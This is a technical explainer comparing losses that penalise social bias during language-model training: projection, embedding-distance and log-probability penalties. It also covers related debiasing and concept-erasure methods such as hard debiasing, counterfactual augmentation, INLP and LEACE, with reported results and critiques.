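# Penalising social bias while training a language model: projection, embedding-distance and log-probability losses compared

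## How a language model predicts words, and what a bias penalty adds

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting it one word at a time. Developers train the model on a large body of writing, from which it learns grammar and facts, as well as associations between social groups and jobs, character traits or crimes. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, give a standard example: "doctor" occurs near male pronouns more often than near female ones, and a model can reproduce or enlarge that imbalance.

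One way to weaken such associations is to add a second loss to the ordinary training objective. This loss is a penalty that grows when the model treats paired words such as "she" and "he" differently. Following a single prediction through the model shows what a penalty can act on.

### From text to probabilities

A causal language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Tokens are whole words in the older models and often fragments of words in newer ones. For each token it has read, the model looks up a stored vector, the input embedding, and passes these vectors through several layers. The penalty studies of 2019 used LSTM layers, which are recurrent networks that read one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021), in *REDDITBIAS*, tried to debias DialoGPT, a dialogue model with transformer layers, in which every position can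 draw directly on all earlier ones. Both designs produce a single vector at each position, the hidden state h, which has a few hundred numbers in these small models and several thousand in large ones. The preceding text can influence the next prediction only through h.

The model also stores an output embedding e_w for every token w in its vocabulary. The dot product h · e_w (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results) is the score of that token. Some models add a constant to each token's score, which engineers confusingly call a "bias" and which has nothing to do with the social kind. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

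P(w) = exp(h · e_w) / Σ_v exp(h · e_v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The exponential makes all the values positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three words, and after "The nurse said that" it gives "she" a score of 3 and "he" and "they" a score of 2 each. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 58, 21 and 21 per cent. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the other scores are. The odds between "she" and "he" therefore depend only on the hidden state and the two output embeddings.

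### What ordinary training rewards

During training the model sees real text and adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. For a text of T tokens x_1 to x_T, the language-modelling loss is

L_LM = −(1/T) Σ_t log P(x_t | earlier tokens)

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019) write the word-prediction loss as a cross-entropy over the whole vocabulary. For each prediction, this equals the negative log-probability of the word that actually came next, because the terms for all other words are multiplied by zero.

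Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, measured on text outside the training data. Bordia and Bowman's unpenalised LSTM had a perplexity of 62.56 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly news text, and 118.01 on a sample of CNN and Daily Mail articles. A perplexity of 118 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 118 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, but perplexities measured on different texts, like these two, are not comparable.

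The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If "she" follows a certain kind of sentence about nurses three times as often as "he" does, a model that fits the text perfectly makes "she" three times as probable. So better ordinary training does not remove the imbalance. It is less clear whether models also exaggerate it. Qian and colleagues measured how unevenly gender-neutral words appear near male and female words in Daily Mail text, and their score rose from 0.213 in the training data to 0.282 in text that their model generated. Bordia and Bowman used a similar measure on similar news text, and their score fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

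### What "bias" means in a bias specification

Before anyone can penalise a bias, somebody has to write down which words it concerns. Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing*, gave this list of words a fixed form, the bias specification. An explicit specification has two sets of target terms, T₁ and T₂, and one or two sets of attribute terms, A₁ and A₂. An implicit specification has the target sets alone. Barikeri and colleagues use explicit specifications in which the target terms name a minoritised and a dominant group, while the attribute terms are stereotypes of the minoritised group and their rough opposites. Some of their entries for gender and religion:

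| | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | women, girl, wife | muslims, islam |
| T₂ | men, boy, husband | christians, christianity |
| A₁ | nurse, secretary | dangerous, threat |
| A₂ | surgeon, manager | safety, friend |

They took the stereotypes from sociological literature and then looked for loose antonyms. By hand they also matched target terms across the two groups, such as "muslim" with "christian" and "islam" with "christianity". All three penalties work on these pairs. The matching involves judgement, and some of it is debatable: the religion list also pairs "arabs" with "americans". (Readers who go to the 2019 paper should know that its own gender example has the roles the other way round, with science and art words as targets and male and female words as attributes.)

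In this narrow sense, a model is explicitly biased when it relates the two target sets unequally to the attribute terms. For example, it may assign a lower probability to "christians are dangerous" than to "muslims are dangerous", or its vector for "muslim" may be closer to the vector for "dangerous" than its vector for "christian" is. A model is implicitly biased when the vectors for the two target sets fall into separable groups, even if no named attribute is closer to one group than to the other.

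This is a much narrower meaning of "bias" than most people have in mind. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, start from systematic unequal treatment of people and distinguish two harms that can follow: demeaning or stereotyped portrayal, and an unfair distribution of opportunities such as jobs. They reviewed 304 papers and concluded that the field's methods cover very limited definitions of gender bias. A specification with a few dozen words is certainly limited, but it is practical because the model's own vectors and probabilities give a number for it at every training step, and that number has a gradient.

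### The penalised objective

The penalised loss has the general form

L = λ_LM · L_LM + λ_D · L_D

where L_D is the penalty and the two λ's are weights. Their ratio sets the balance, so many papers fix λ_LM at 1 and report a single penalty weight λ. Training then tends towards a point where any further reduction of the penalty would cost as much in language-modelling loss as it gains.

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) lists fifteen losses meant to reduce bias, which act on embeddings, attention weights or predicted probabilities, and notes that these are more often added to the original loss than used alone. One exception is *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tunes with an equalising loss and no language-modelling term. This loss makes the next-token distributions more similar for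 prompts that differ only in the group they mention.

Three penalties have had a direct comparison on one model:

- The projection penalty pushes the representations of attribute terms to have no component in the bias subspace, the few directions that account for most of the difference between paired terms.
- The distance penalty pushes two paired terms to have the same cosine similarity to an attribute term.
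- The log-probability penalty pushes the model to predict two paired terms with equal probability.

The penalties apply at different points. Take the sentence "that Muslim is dangerous". Barikeri and colleagues apply the log-probability penalty where a target term occurs, here "Muslim", so it acts on the prediction the model makes after reading "that". Qian and colleagues apply theirs at every position, whether or not a gendered word comes next. The 2021 versions of the distance and projection penalties apply at the attribute term, here "dangerous". They act on the hidden state after the model has read that word, which is the vector it uses to predict the next one. Bordia and Bowman's earlier projection penalty acts on the table of word embeddings once per training step, so it isn't tied to a position in the text.

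These choices also determine which parameters the penalty can change. At each step the optimiser shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and a penalty can directly shift only the parameters used to calculate it. The hidden state depends on the input embeddings and all the layers below it, so a penalty on the hidden state reaches nearly the whole network. The log-probability and distance penalties also involve the output embeddings of the paired terms. A penalty on the embedding table directly changes only that table, and affects the remaining layers only as the language-modelling loss adapts them to the changed embeddings. Bordia and Bowman acknowledge that bias can still enter through the other parameters. They tried penalising input and output embeddings together, but perplexity rose far more than with either alone, and they report results only for the input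 embeddings.

A developer can further limit which weights training changes by freezing parts of the model. One method in the survey by Gallegos and colleagues inserts small new layers between the existing ones and trains only the new layers.

### Why "hard debiasing" is the wrong name for a penalty

Barikeri and colleagues call their projection penalty a "hard debiasing loss". The name comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which describes a method for altering a finished word embedding, a table with one fixed vector of 300 numbers per word. For each word that should be neutral, the method subtracts w_B, the part of the word's vector w that lies in the gender subspace, and rescales w − w_B to length one, so the gender component is exactly zero. A further step, which the penalty lacks, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother"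 and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally far from both. The method involves no training, so no other objective can restore the gender component.

A penalty pulls a vector's component along the bias direction towards zero. Let c be that component, and let a be the value that suits next-word prediction best. If the language-modelling loss is ½(c − a)² and the penalty is ½λc², the total is lowest at c = a/(1 + λ). A weight λ of 1 halves the component and a weight of 9 leaves a tenth of it, but no finite weight brings it to zero. A penalty on the absolute value, λ|c|, does bring it to zero in this toy case once λ is at least as large as |a|. A real network may not get there, because it shares its parameters across millions of contexts and trains for a limited number of steps. Even if the component were zero at the training positions, it might not be zero in a new sentence, whereas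 subtraction removes it from any vector it is applied to.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also had a "soft" method, which resembles a penalty. It transforms the embedding to shrink the gender component of neutral words while preserving the similarities between words, and a weight λ sets the balance between these two aims. It matches the hard method only when λ is large. Crowd workers judged 19 per cent of the top 150 "she is to he" analogies from the original embedding to be stereotyped. Hard debiasing reduced that share to 6 per cent, and the soft method, with λ set to 0.2, reduced it by less. Bordia and Bowman accurately describe their own penalty as the softer variation.

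### Changing the data instead of the loss

The usual alternative to a penalty is counterfactual data augmentation, which changes the training text instead of the objective. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu and colleagues (2018) used a dictionary of gendered pairs to replace each gendered word in a corpus with its counterpart, then trained on the original and the altered copy together. For example, the altered copy of "The woman cleaned the kitchen" is "The man cleaned the kitchen". Some replacements depend on grammar. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay and colleagues (2019) point out that "her teacher was proud of her" has to become "his teacher was proud of him", with "her" replaced first by "his" and then by "him". Lu and colleagues also leave a gendered word unchanged when it refers to a named person, so that "queen" does not become "king" in a sentence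 about Elizabeth.

With both copies in the corpus, "she" and "he" follow equally often after any context that contains no gendered word or name, so the ordinary loss favours giving them equal probabilities there. In the augmented text, "she" is still more common after "The woman said that", and "he" after "The man said that". Barikeri and colleagues use a smaller, one-directional version. They take stereotyped phrases from Reddit, replace the minoritised group with the dominant one, and fine-tune on both versions, so the model still trains on "that Muslim is dangerous" as well as the same sentence about a Christian.

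Full augmentation doubles the training text. It can also produce nonsense, such as the example repeated in *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) of a man who has hot flashes because of menopause. Hall Maudslay and colleagues avoid the doubling by swapping text with probability one half instead of adding copies.

Augmentation remains a standard baseline, but its results are uneven. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that it does well on particular datasets and generalises poorly to others. In 2026, Lan and colleagues tested it on Llama-2 using CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of paired sentences where a score of 50 means no preference for the stereotype. Augmentation improved the gender score from 60.30 to 58.33 but worsened the race score from 67.60 to 71.40. Developers can also combine augmentation with a penalty, as Qian and colleagues did for one of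 their models.

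## The projection penalty: removing a bias direction from representations

The projection penalty is based on the claim that the difference between "she" and "he", and between other such pairs, lies mostly along a few directions in the space of word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues made this claim about already trained word embeddings in 2016, and later versions of the penalty use nearly the same method to find their directions.

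### Finding the bias direction

The simplest gender direction is the vector for "she" minus the vector for "he". But a single pair is noisy because its words can have other uses. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", is used as a verb when talking about regulations. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested ten pairs on words that crowd workers had listed as female or male, counting how often each word was closer to the matching member of the pair. For words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", this happened 92 per cent of the time with "she" and "he", but 75 per cent of the time with "Mary" and "John".

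So they pooled the pairs. Let u_i and v_i be the vectors of the i-th pair. The half-difference d_i = (u_i − v_i)/2 runs from the midpoint of the pair to one of its members. Stack the half-differences as the rows of a matrix C and take its singular value decomposition:

C = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are orthogonal unit vectors b_1, b_2 and so on. The squared singular value σ_j² is the sum of the squared components of all the half-differences along b_j. Dividing it by the sum of the squared singular values gives the share of the variation that b_j covers. For example, if the squared singular values are 6, 2, 1 and 1, b_1 covers 60 per cent. The bias subspace B is spanned by the first k of these vectors.

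If all ten differences were parallel, b_1 would account for all of their variation. In the Google News embedding they were not, but b_1 still accounted for most of it, and far more than it would for ten random vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used k = 1 and named the direction g. Across 327 occupation words, the average absolute cosine with g was only 0.08, where a vector parallel to g would score 1. This small value matters for an objection discussed below.

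### Neutralise, equalise, soften

Neutralising, as described earlier, subtracts the part of a word vector w that lies in the subspace, w_B = Σ_j (w · b_j) b_j, and rescales the result. It applies only to words that ought to be neutral, so someone has to choose them. Bolukbasi and colleagues found it easier to list the exceptions. They picked 218 gendered words using dictionary definitions, trained a linear classifier on them to find more, and ended up with 6,449 gendered words in a vocabulary of three million. They treated all other words as neutral.

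Equalising adjusts the gendered pairs themselves. For a pair with mean μ, let ν = μ − μ_B be the part of the mean that lies outside the subspace. Each member u of the pair becomes

ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (u_B − μ_B) / ‖u_B − μ_B‖

The two words now share the same component ν outside B and have opposite components inside it. A neutralised word has no component in B, so its dot product with either word equals its dot product with ν. "Babysit", for example, ends up exactly as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother". But the embedding also loses real distinctions between the two words, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb.

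The training penalties lack this second step, so they can leave a vector closer to "she" than to "he", or the reverse. A vector at right angles to B is equally close to both words only if the difference between them lies wholly inside B. When B is fitted to many pairs at once, each pair's difference has a small component outside it.

The soft alternative looks for a linear transformation T of the whole embedding that minimises

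‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖²_F + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²_F

Here the columns of W are all the word vectors, the columns of N are the neutral ones, and ‖·‖²_F (the squared Frobenius norm) is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term preserves the similarities between words, and the second shrinks the gender component of the neutral ones. Debiasing barely changed the score on a standard analogy benchmark, which was 57.0 for the original embedding, 57.0 for the hard-debiased one and 56.8 for the soft-debiased one.

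### From soft debiasing to a training loss

Bordia and Bowman kept the second term and let the language-modelling loss take the place of the first. Their penalty is

L_B = λ ‖NB‖²_F

where the rows of N are now the embeddings of the neutral words and the columns of B are the bias directions. Each entry of NB is the component of one word along one direction, so the penalty is the sum of all these components squared. They chose k so that the subspace covers 50 per cent of the variation among the pairs, and recomputed both matrices at every training step, because the embeddings keep moving.

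With B held fixed, the gradient of ‖NB‖²_F for a single word is twice the part of its vector that lies in B. Each update therefore removes a small fraction of that part from every neutral word in the table. The language-modelling loss changes a word's input embedding only when the word appears in the training text, so it regularly pulls common words back towards whatever predicts text best but does little to counteract the penalty for rare words. Because the penalty uses raw dot products, a model can also lower L_B by shortening a vector without changing its angle to the gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead rescale every vector to length one.

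Bordia and Bowman used a three-layer LSTM with 1,150 hidden units per layer and 400-dimensional embeddings. They trained it separately on the Penn Treebank, on WikiText-2 (a set of curated Wikipedia articles about twice that size) and on a 1% sample of sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles. They made a separate list of gendered pairs for each corpus. The printed lists put "wife" among the male words and "husband" among the female ones. This doesn't affect the subspace, because reversing the sign of a difference vector doesn't change the singular directions. It would distort the bias measurements if they used the same lists for those, but it is unclear from the paper whether they did.

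They measured bias in text that the trained models generated, about a million tokens for each setting. The score of a word w is

bias(w) = log [ P(w | female words nearby) / P(w | male words nearby) ]

so zero is neutral, and a score of 1 means that w is about 2.7 times as likely near female words as near male ones. "Nearby" has two definitions. The fixed context takes ten words on each side, all with equal weight. The "infinite" context has no cut-off, but the weight of a gendered word shrinks by 5 per cent with each word of distance. From the scores they computed the mean absolute bias μ, and also the slope β of a regression that predicts a word's score in the generated text from its score in the training text. A slope of 1 would mean that the model passes on the imbalances of its training data in full, and a negative slope would mean that it reverses them.

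These are the results for CNN/Daily Mail:

| λ | μ, fixed | β, fixed | μ, infinite | β, infinite | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 118.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 116.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 116.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 121.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 1.71 | 0.31 | 120.55 |

With the fixed context, the slope falls from 0.22 to 0.14 at λ = 0.5, and perplexity improves slightly. At λ = 1, the gain almost disappears and the mean bias is higher than without any penalty. Bordia and Bowman attribute this to the model becoming unstable when the penalty weight is large.

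The infinite-context results are harder to count as a success. The slope falls here too, but the mean absolute bias nearly doubles at the smallest weight and stays above its starting value at every larger one. Bordia and Bowman write that the two kinds of context give the same pattern, which is true of WikiText-2 but not of the Penn Treebank or CNN/Daily Mail, where every penalised model has a higher infinite-context mean than the unpenalised one. The slope can fall while the mean rises because the slope measures only associations that were already in the training text, whereas the mean also counts new ones. The penalised models may have lost some old associations and picked up others more or less at random.

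Scores for single words show the same pattern. In the CNN/Daily Mail models, "makeup" drops from 1.63 to 0.07 at λ = 0.1 but is back at 1.09 at λ = 0.8. At λ = 1, "designer" scores −1.53 (strongly male) and "designers" scores 1.11 (strongly female). Gender stereotypes don't explain this difference between singular and plural, so a good part of the variation is probably noise. The tables give one figure per setting and no spread across training runs.

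The best weight also differs between corpora. The fixed-context slope was lowest at λ = 0.01 on both the Penn Treebank, where it fell from 0.40 to 0.31, and WikiText-2, where it fell from 0.29 to 0.20. At λ = 0.5, the best setting for CNN/Daily Mail, the slope was 0.39 on the Penn Treebank, which is almost no improvement, and 0.31 on WikiText-2, which is no improvement at all. There is therefore some evidence that the penalty works, but it is limited to a moderate reduction on one measure, and the weight has to be found by trial for each corpus. Qian and colleagues later reran the penalty as a baseline for their own loss.

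All these figures come from models with penalised input embeddings only, because of the jump in perplexity mentioned earlier. Bordia and Bowman do not explain the jump, but the roles of the two tables suggest a reason. The input embedding of "nurse" affects what the model predicts after reading "nurse", while the output embedding affects how likely the model is to predict "nurse" after a word such as "she". Penalising both tables suppresses the direct links between gender and occupation in both directions, and much ordinary text depends on one or the other. Penalising only the input embeddings leaves the output half of the association unpenalised.

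### The version for transformers

In a transformer, a word's vector changes with its context from the first layer on, so a penalty on the embedding table reaches even less of what the model computes. Barikeri and colleagues moved the penalty to the other end of the network. They take the output embeddings of the paired target terms, form the same half-differences, and keep the smallest number of singular directions that covers at least 50 per cent of the variation. Whenever an attribute term such as "dangerous" occurs in the training text, they add

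L = Σ_j | b_j ⟨a, b_j⟩ |

where a is the hidden state after the model has read the attribute term and ⟨a, b_j⟩ is a dot product. Since b_j has length one, each term is simply the size of a's component along b_j. It makes sense to compare a hidden state with directions built from output embeddings, because the model itself multiplies the two together to score the next token.

Besides acting in a different place, this penalty differs from the 2019 one in three ways. It covers only the listed stereotypes of the minoritised group, it applies only where one of them occurs, and it uses the absolute size of the component instead of its square, so the pull towards zero does not weaken as the component gets small. This version made both of the significant religious biases in DialoGPT insignificant.

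The quality of the subspace depends on the word pairs used to define it. There are only five pairs for Muslims and Christians, and the debatable match of "arabs" with "americans" brings some nationality into the directions. The 50 per cent rule can also leave nearly half of the variation among the pairs outside the penalised subspace. The penalty on the final hidden state constrains the prediction of the next token, but later positions in a transformer draw on the lower-layer vectors at this position. Training with the penalty changes those vectors too, but the loss does not require them to be free of the bias component.

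### The objection: stereotyped words still cluster

All of this assumes that a word without a component along the bias direction is no longer biased. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested this assumption on the hard-debiased Google News embedding and on a "gender-neutral" version of GloVe, a standard algorithm for learning word vectors. Zhao and colleagues had produced the GloVe version in 2018 by changing the training loss to concentrate gender in the last coordinate of each vector and push the remaining coordinates of neutral words to be at right angles to the gender direction. That change is very close to a projection penalty, so the objection applies to training losses as much as to subtracting the bias direction after training.

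Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding, excluding words that are gendered by definition. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the words' debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original gender labels for 92.5 per cent of the words in the hard-debiased embedding, compared with 99.9 per cent before debiasing. For the GloVe version, the match fell from 100 to 85.6 per cent.

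They then trained a nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine, on 1,000 strongly biased words and used it to predict the gender label of 4,000 others. It labelled 88.88 per cent correctly after hard debiasing (98.25 before) and 96.53 per cent with the GloVe version (98.65 before). Association tests still linked male names to career words and female names to family words. The number of male-biased words among a profession's 100 or so nearest neighbours still correlated with its original bias, at 0.606 after hard debiasing and 0.747 before. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

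Removing the gender component leaves a typical occupation's neighbourhood almost unchanged because the component contributes little to similarity. The dot product of two word vectors is the sum of a part inside the bias subspace and a part outside it. If two occupations each have the average component of 0.08 along the gender direction g, the inside part adds 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, to their cosine similarity. The share is larger at the extremes. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67 per cent of the similarity between "softball" and "receptionist" to gender. They proposed a measure of such "indirect bias", but it compares two words' similarity with and without their components along g. Once neutralising has set those components to zero, the measure is always zero and cannot detect any bias that remains.

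Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but "does not determine it". They regard offensive analogies as a minor concern and worry more about systems such as a résumé classifier, which could learn to score one cluster of stereotyped words above another without using a gendered word.

Part of the clustering surely reflects subject matter. The most extreme words include "bra" and "breastfeeding" on one side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the other, and an embedding should keep clothing and sport apart even in a world without stereotypes. The figure of 92.5 per cent therefore overstates how much bias is left. But the résumé classifier can still exploit the clusters, whatever their origin, and so can a language model with penalised input embeddings. Its later layers are nonlinear and receive a vector that still places "nurse" among the words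 that "she" tends to follow, and training on the language-modelling loss encourages them to use it. Bordia and Bowman knew of the critique and conceded that their debiased models very probably contained bias that their measure could not detect.

### Learning the directions instead of choosing them

Both critics co-wrote the first reply, *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which attributed the problem to the hand-picked direction and replaced it with directions learned from labelled examples. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. The classifier's prediction depends on a vector only through its dot product with a weight vector w, so multiplying all the data by P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖² makes that classifier useless. A newly trained classifier can usually find another direction that predicts gender, so INLP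 removes that one too and repeats until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. The vectors are then called "linearly guarded".

After removing ten hand-picked directions (difference vectors computed from the standard list of gendered pairs), Ravfogel and colleagues could still train a linear classifier to recover gender with 80.7 per cent accuracy. After they removed ten learned directions, accuracy was 54.4 per cent. This is the most relevant result for the penalties described above, because they use hand-picked directions, and usually fewer than ten.

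After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors, the accuracy of linear classifiers at predicting gender dropped from 100 to 49.3 per cent. The overlap between clusters and gender fell from 100 per cent to 0.31, and the association tests no longer showed a significant effect. INLP therefore fixes much of what the critique identified, but not all of it. A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy, and the neighbour correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" will keep male-biased neighbours as long as it sits among other scientific professions, which repeats the subject-matter defence.

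Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) showed in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that thirty-five rounds were more than necessary. A single projection along the difference between the two groups' mean vectors gave comparable linear guarding and disturbed the rest of the space less. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained why one projection is enough in *LEACE*, proving that vectors are linearly guarded if and only if every group has the same mean vector.

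One half of the proof shows that no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess if all groups have the same mean vector. A linear predictor outputs b + Wx. For any convex loss, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average output, which is b + W times the group's mean vector. If the means are equal, this average output is the same for every group, so always guessing it does at least as well as the linear predictor. The other half shows that if the means differ, some linear predictor does beat the best constant guess.

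There are many ways to make the means equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least in mean squared distance. For two groups with mean difference δ, overall mean m and an invertible covariance matrix S, the general formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [ δᵀS⁻¹(x − m) ] / [ δᵀS⁻¹δ ]

Like neutralising, LEACE subtracts a multiple of a single vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues use a direction that separates "she" from "he", whereas LEACE uses the line between the average female-labelled item and the average male-labelled item, whatever makes them differ. After neutralising, the average stereotypically female word and the average stereotypically male word still differ, and a linear classifier needs only that difference.

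### What the guarantees cover

The guarantee is exact, but only for the vectors and labels used to fit the method. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, note that LEACE equalises the means of the data used to fit it, but not necessarily those of new data. In their word-vector experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words as male or female by projecting them onto the difference between "he" and "she", so this hand-picked direction still determines what counts as gender, even though it no longer determines what to remove.

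A guarantee that holds for the whole population also need not hold for subgroups. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to vectors that BERT, an older transformer, had computed for short biographies. They then measured the gap between the shares of women and men in a profession whose profession a classifier recognised correctly. Erasing gender reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 after they refitted the classifier on the erased vectors. LEACE had made gender linearly unpredictable across all the biographies, but the gap is measured within a profession, where the mean vectors for men and women may still differ.

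He and colleagues prove that this conflict is not due to a flaw in LEACE. Suppose that in some dataset 90 per cent of the women are nurses and 10 per cent surgeons, with the proportions reversed for men, and that erasure has given nurses of both sexes the same mean vector, m_N, and surgeons of both sexes the same mean vector, m_S. Then the mean for women is 0.9 m_N + 0.1 m_S and the mean for men is 0.1 m_N + 0.9 m_S. They differ by 0.8 (m_N − m_S), which is zero only if nurses and surgeons have the same mean, in which case no linear classifier can tell the professions apart. So whenever profession and gender are associated, an eraser cannot guard gender both overall and within professions while keeping a linear trace of the profession. The proof applies to any kind of data, but He and colleagues tested this on image embeddings, where gaps within groups survived LEACE in all four models they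 tried with face photographs.

Ravfogel and colleagues had seen the problem, so for the biographies they trained each INLP classifier on members of a single profession. With BERT vectors and a classifier fitted to the projected vectors, their gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy in predicting professions fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent. With LEACE and a refitted classifier, accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 78.1 per cent.

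Linear erasure methods aren't designed to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering gender. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested several erasure methods against such classifiers. On vectors from a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions, the classifiers still recovered gender at 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier method. Their own method, which repeatedly retrains a small network to reduce statistical dependence on gender, brought this down to about chance. It reduced accuracy at predicting professions less with vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model than with BERT's, which suggests that more capable models already keep gender and profession more separate. These results are empirical. Theorems for nonlinear erasure exist, as in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure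 and Steering* (2026), but they describe an ideal solution that the training procedure may not reach. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

Linear guarding is more useful at a language model's last hidden state, where the next step is a dot product with the output embeddings, than at the embeddings or middle layers, where everything downstream is nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues therefore also applied LEACE at every layer in turn, in models of up to 30 billion parameters, but they erased part-of-speech information rather than any social attribute. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the language-modelling loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Language modelling depends heavily on distinguishing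 nouns from verbs, so this increase is little guide to how much erasing gender would raise the loss.

None of these guarantees extends to a projection penalty, which leaves some of the component in place at any ordinary penalty weight and usually targets hand-picked directions. Targeting the difference between group means instead could probably fix the second weakness. Belrose and colleagues suggest building layer-by-layer erasure into training, but add that the optimiser might get around such a constraint by encoding the attribute in a completely nonlinear way. Training with a penalty clearly encourages this too, because the language-modelling loss still falls when the model predicts "she" after "nurse" as often as it occurs in the training text.

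## The distance penalty: making paired terms equally close to a stereotyped word

The distance penalty compares how close two paired terms, such as "she" and "he", are to a stereotyped word, such as "nurse", and penalises the difference. It doesn't need a bias direction, unlike a projection penalty, which can still leave "nurse" closer to "she" than to "he". The idea comes from DebiasNet, which Lauscher and colleagues built in 2019 for already trained word embeddings. Barikeri and colleagues turned it into a training loss for a language model in 2021.

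### DebiasNet

DebiasNet is a small feed-forward network, with five hidden layers of 300 units, that takes a word's vector and returns a replacement for it. Its training examples are triples of words: t₁ from one target set, t₂ from the other, and an attribute term a. Lauscher and colleagues use every possible combination, so nobody has to match the target terms in pairs. If t₁′, t₂′ and a′ are the network's outputs for the three words, the loss for one triple is

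L_D = (cosd(t₁′, a′) − cosd(t₂′, a′))²

where cosd is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine similarity. The ones cancel, so this is the squared difference between two cosines. Cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.04. Cosines of 0.4 and 0.4 give zero, but so do 0.9 and 0.9, or 0 and 0.

Used alone, L_D could therefore wreck the embedding. A network that sent every word to the same vector would make every cosine equal to 1 and reach a loss of zero, with no meaning left. A second loss prevents this by growing as the new vectors turn away from the old ones:

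L_R = cosd(t₁, t₁′) + cosd(t₂, t₂′) + cosd(a, a′)

The network minimises L_D + λL_R, with λ set to 0.2. Because λ multiplies L_R, the term that preserves meaning, raising it weakens the debiasing. Raising the penalty weight in a language model's loss has the opposite effect. L_R covers only the words in the training triples, but the trained network transforms the whole vocabulary, so its effect on the other words depends on how well it generalises.

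In the gender test, the target sets are science words ("physics", "NASA") and art words ("poetry", "Shakespeare"), and the attributes are male and female terms. DebiasNet tries to put "physics" and "poetry" equally close to "he", and also equally close to "she". To get enough training words, Lauscher and colleagues expanded each list with near-synonyms from another embedding and kept the original words for testing. Some additions are odd, such as "beget" and "crony" among the male terms and "jealously" among the female ones.

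They compared DebiasNet with a projection method that removes one direction from every vector, the first singular direction of the differences between every science word and every art word. These are the results for fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia:

| | Association effect | Clustering (%) | SimLex | WordSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.30 | 100 | 38.2 | 73.8 |
| Projection | 0.96 | 62.9 | 38.4 | 73.8 |
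| DebiasNet | 0.05 | 99.8 | 34.1 | 65.1 |
| DebiasNet, then projection | 0.11 | 65.8 | 33.9 | 64.6 |

The association effect measures explicit bias. Each science or art word's score is its mean cosine with the male terms minus its mean cosine with the female terms. The effect is the average score for science words minus the average for art words, divided by the standard deviation of the scores across both sets. The clustering column measures implicit bias as the percentage of words that k-means puts in the correct group, science or art, where chance would be about 50%. SimLex and WordSim are word-similarity benchmarks that show how much ordinary meaning the vectors retain.

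### Why equal distances leave the clusters intact

DebiasNet removed almost all of the explicit bias but almost none of the implicit bias. This is possible because, for vectors of length one, t₁ and t₂ have the same cosine with a exactly when (t₁ − t₂) · a = 0. The difference between "physics" and "poetry" therefore only has to be perpendicular to the vectors of the gender terms, and can be any size in other directions. K-means uses all directions, so it still separates the science terms from the art terms.

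The projection did the reverse because the direction it removes is the main difference between science and art, not the one between male and female. Removing it takes away most of what separated the two word sets, so they overlap afterwards, but the smaller differences that remain still correlate with gender. Gonen and Goldberg's critique was about removing a gender direction, so the figure of 62.9 per cent does not refute it.

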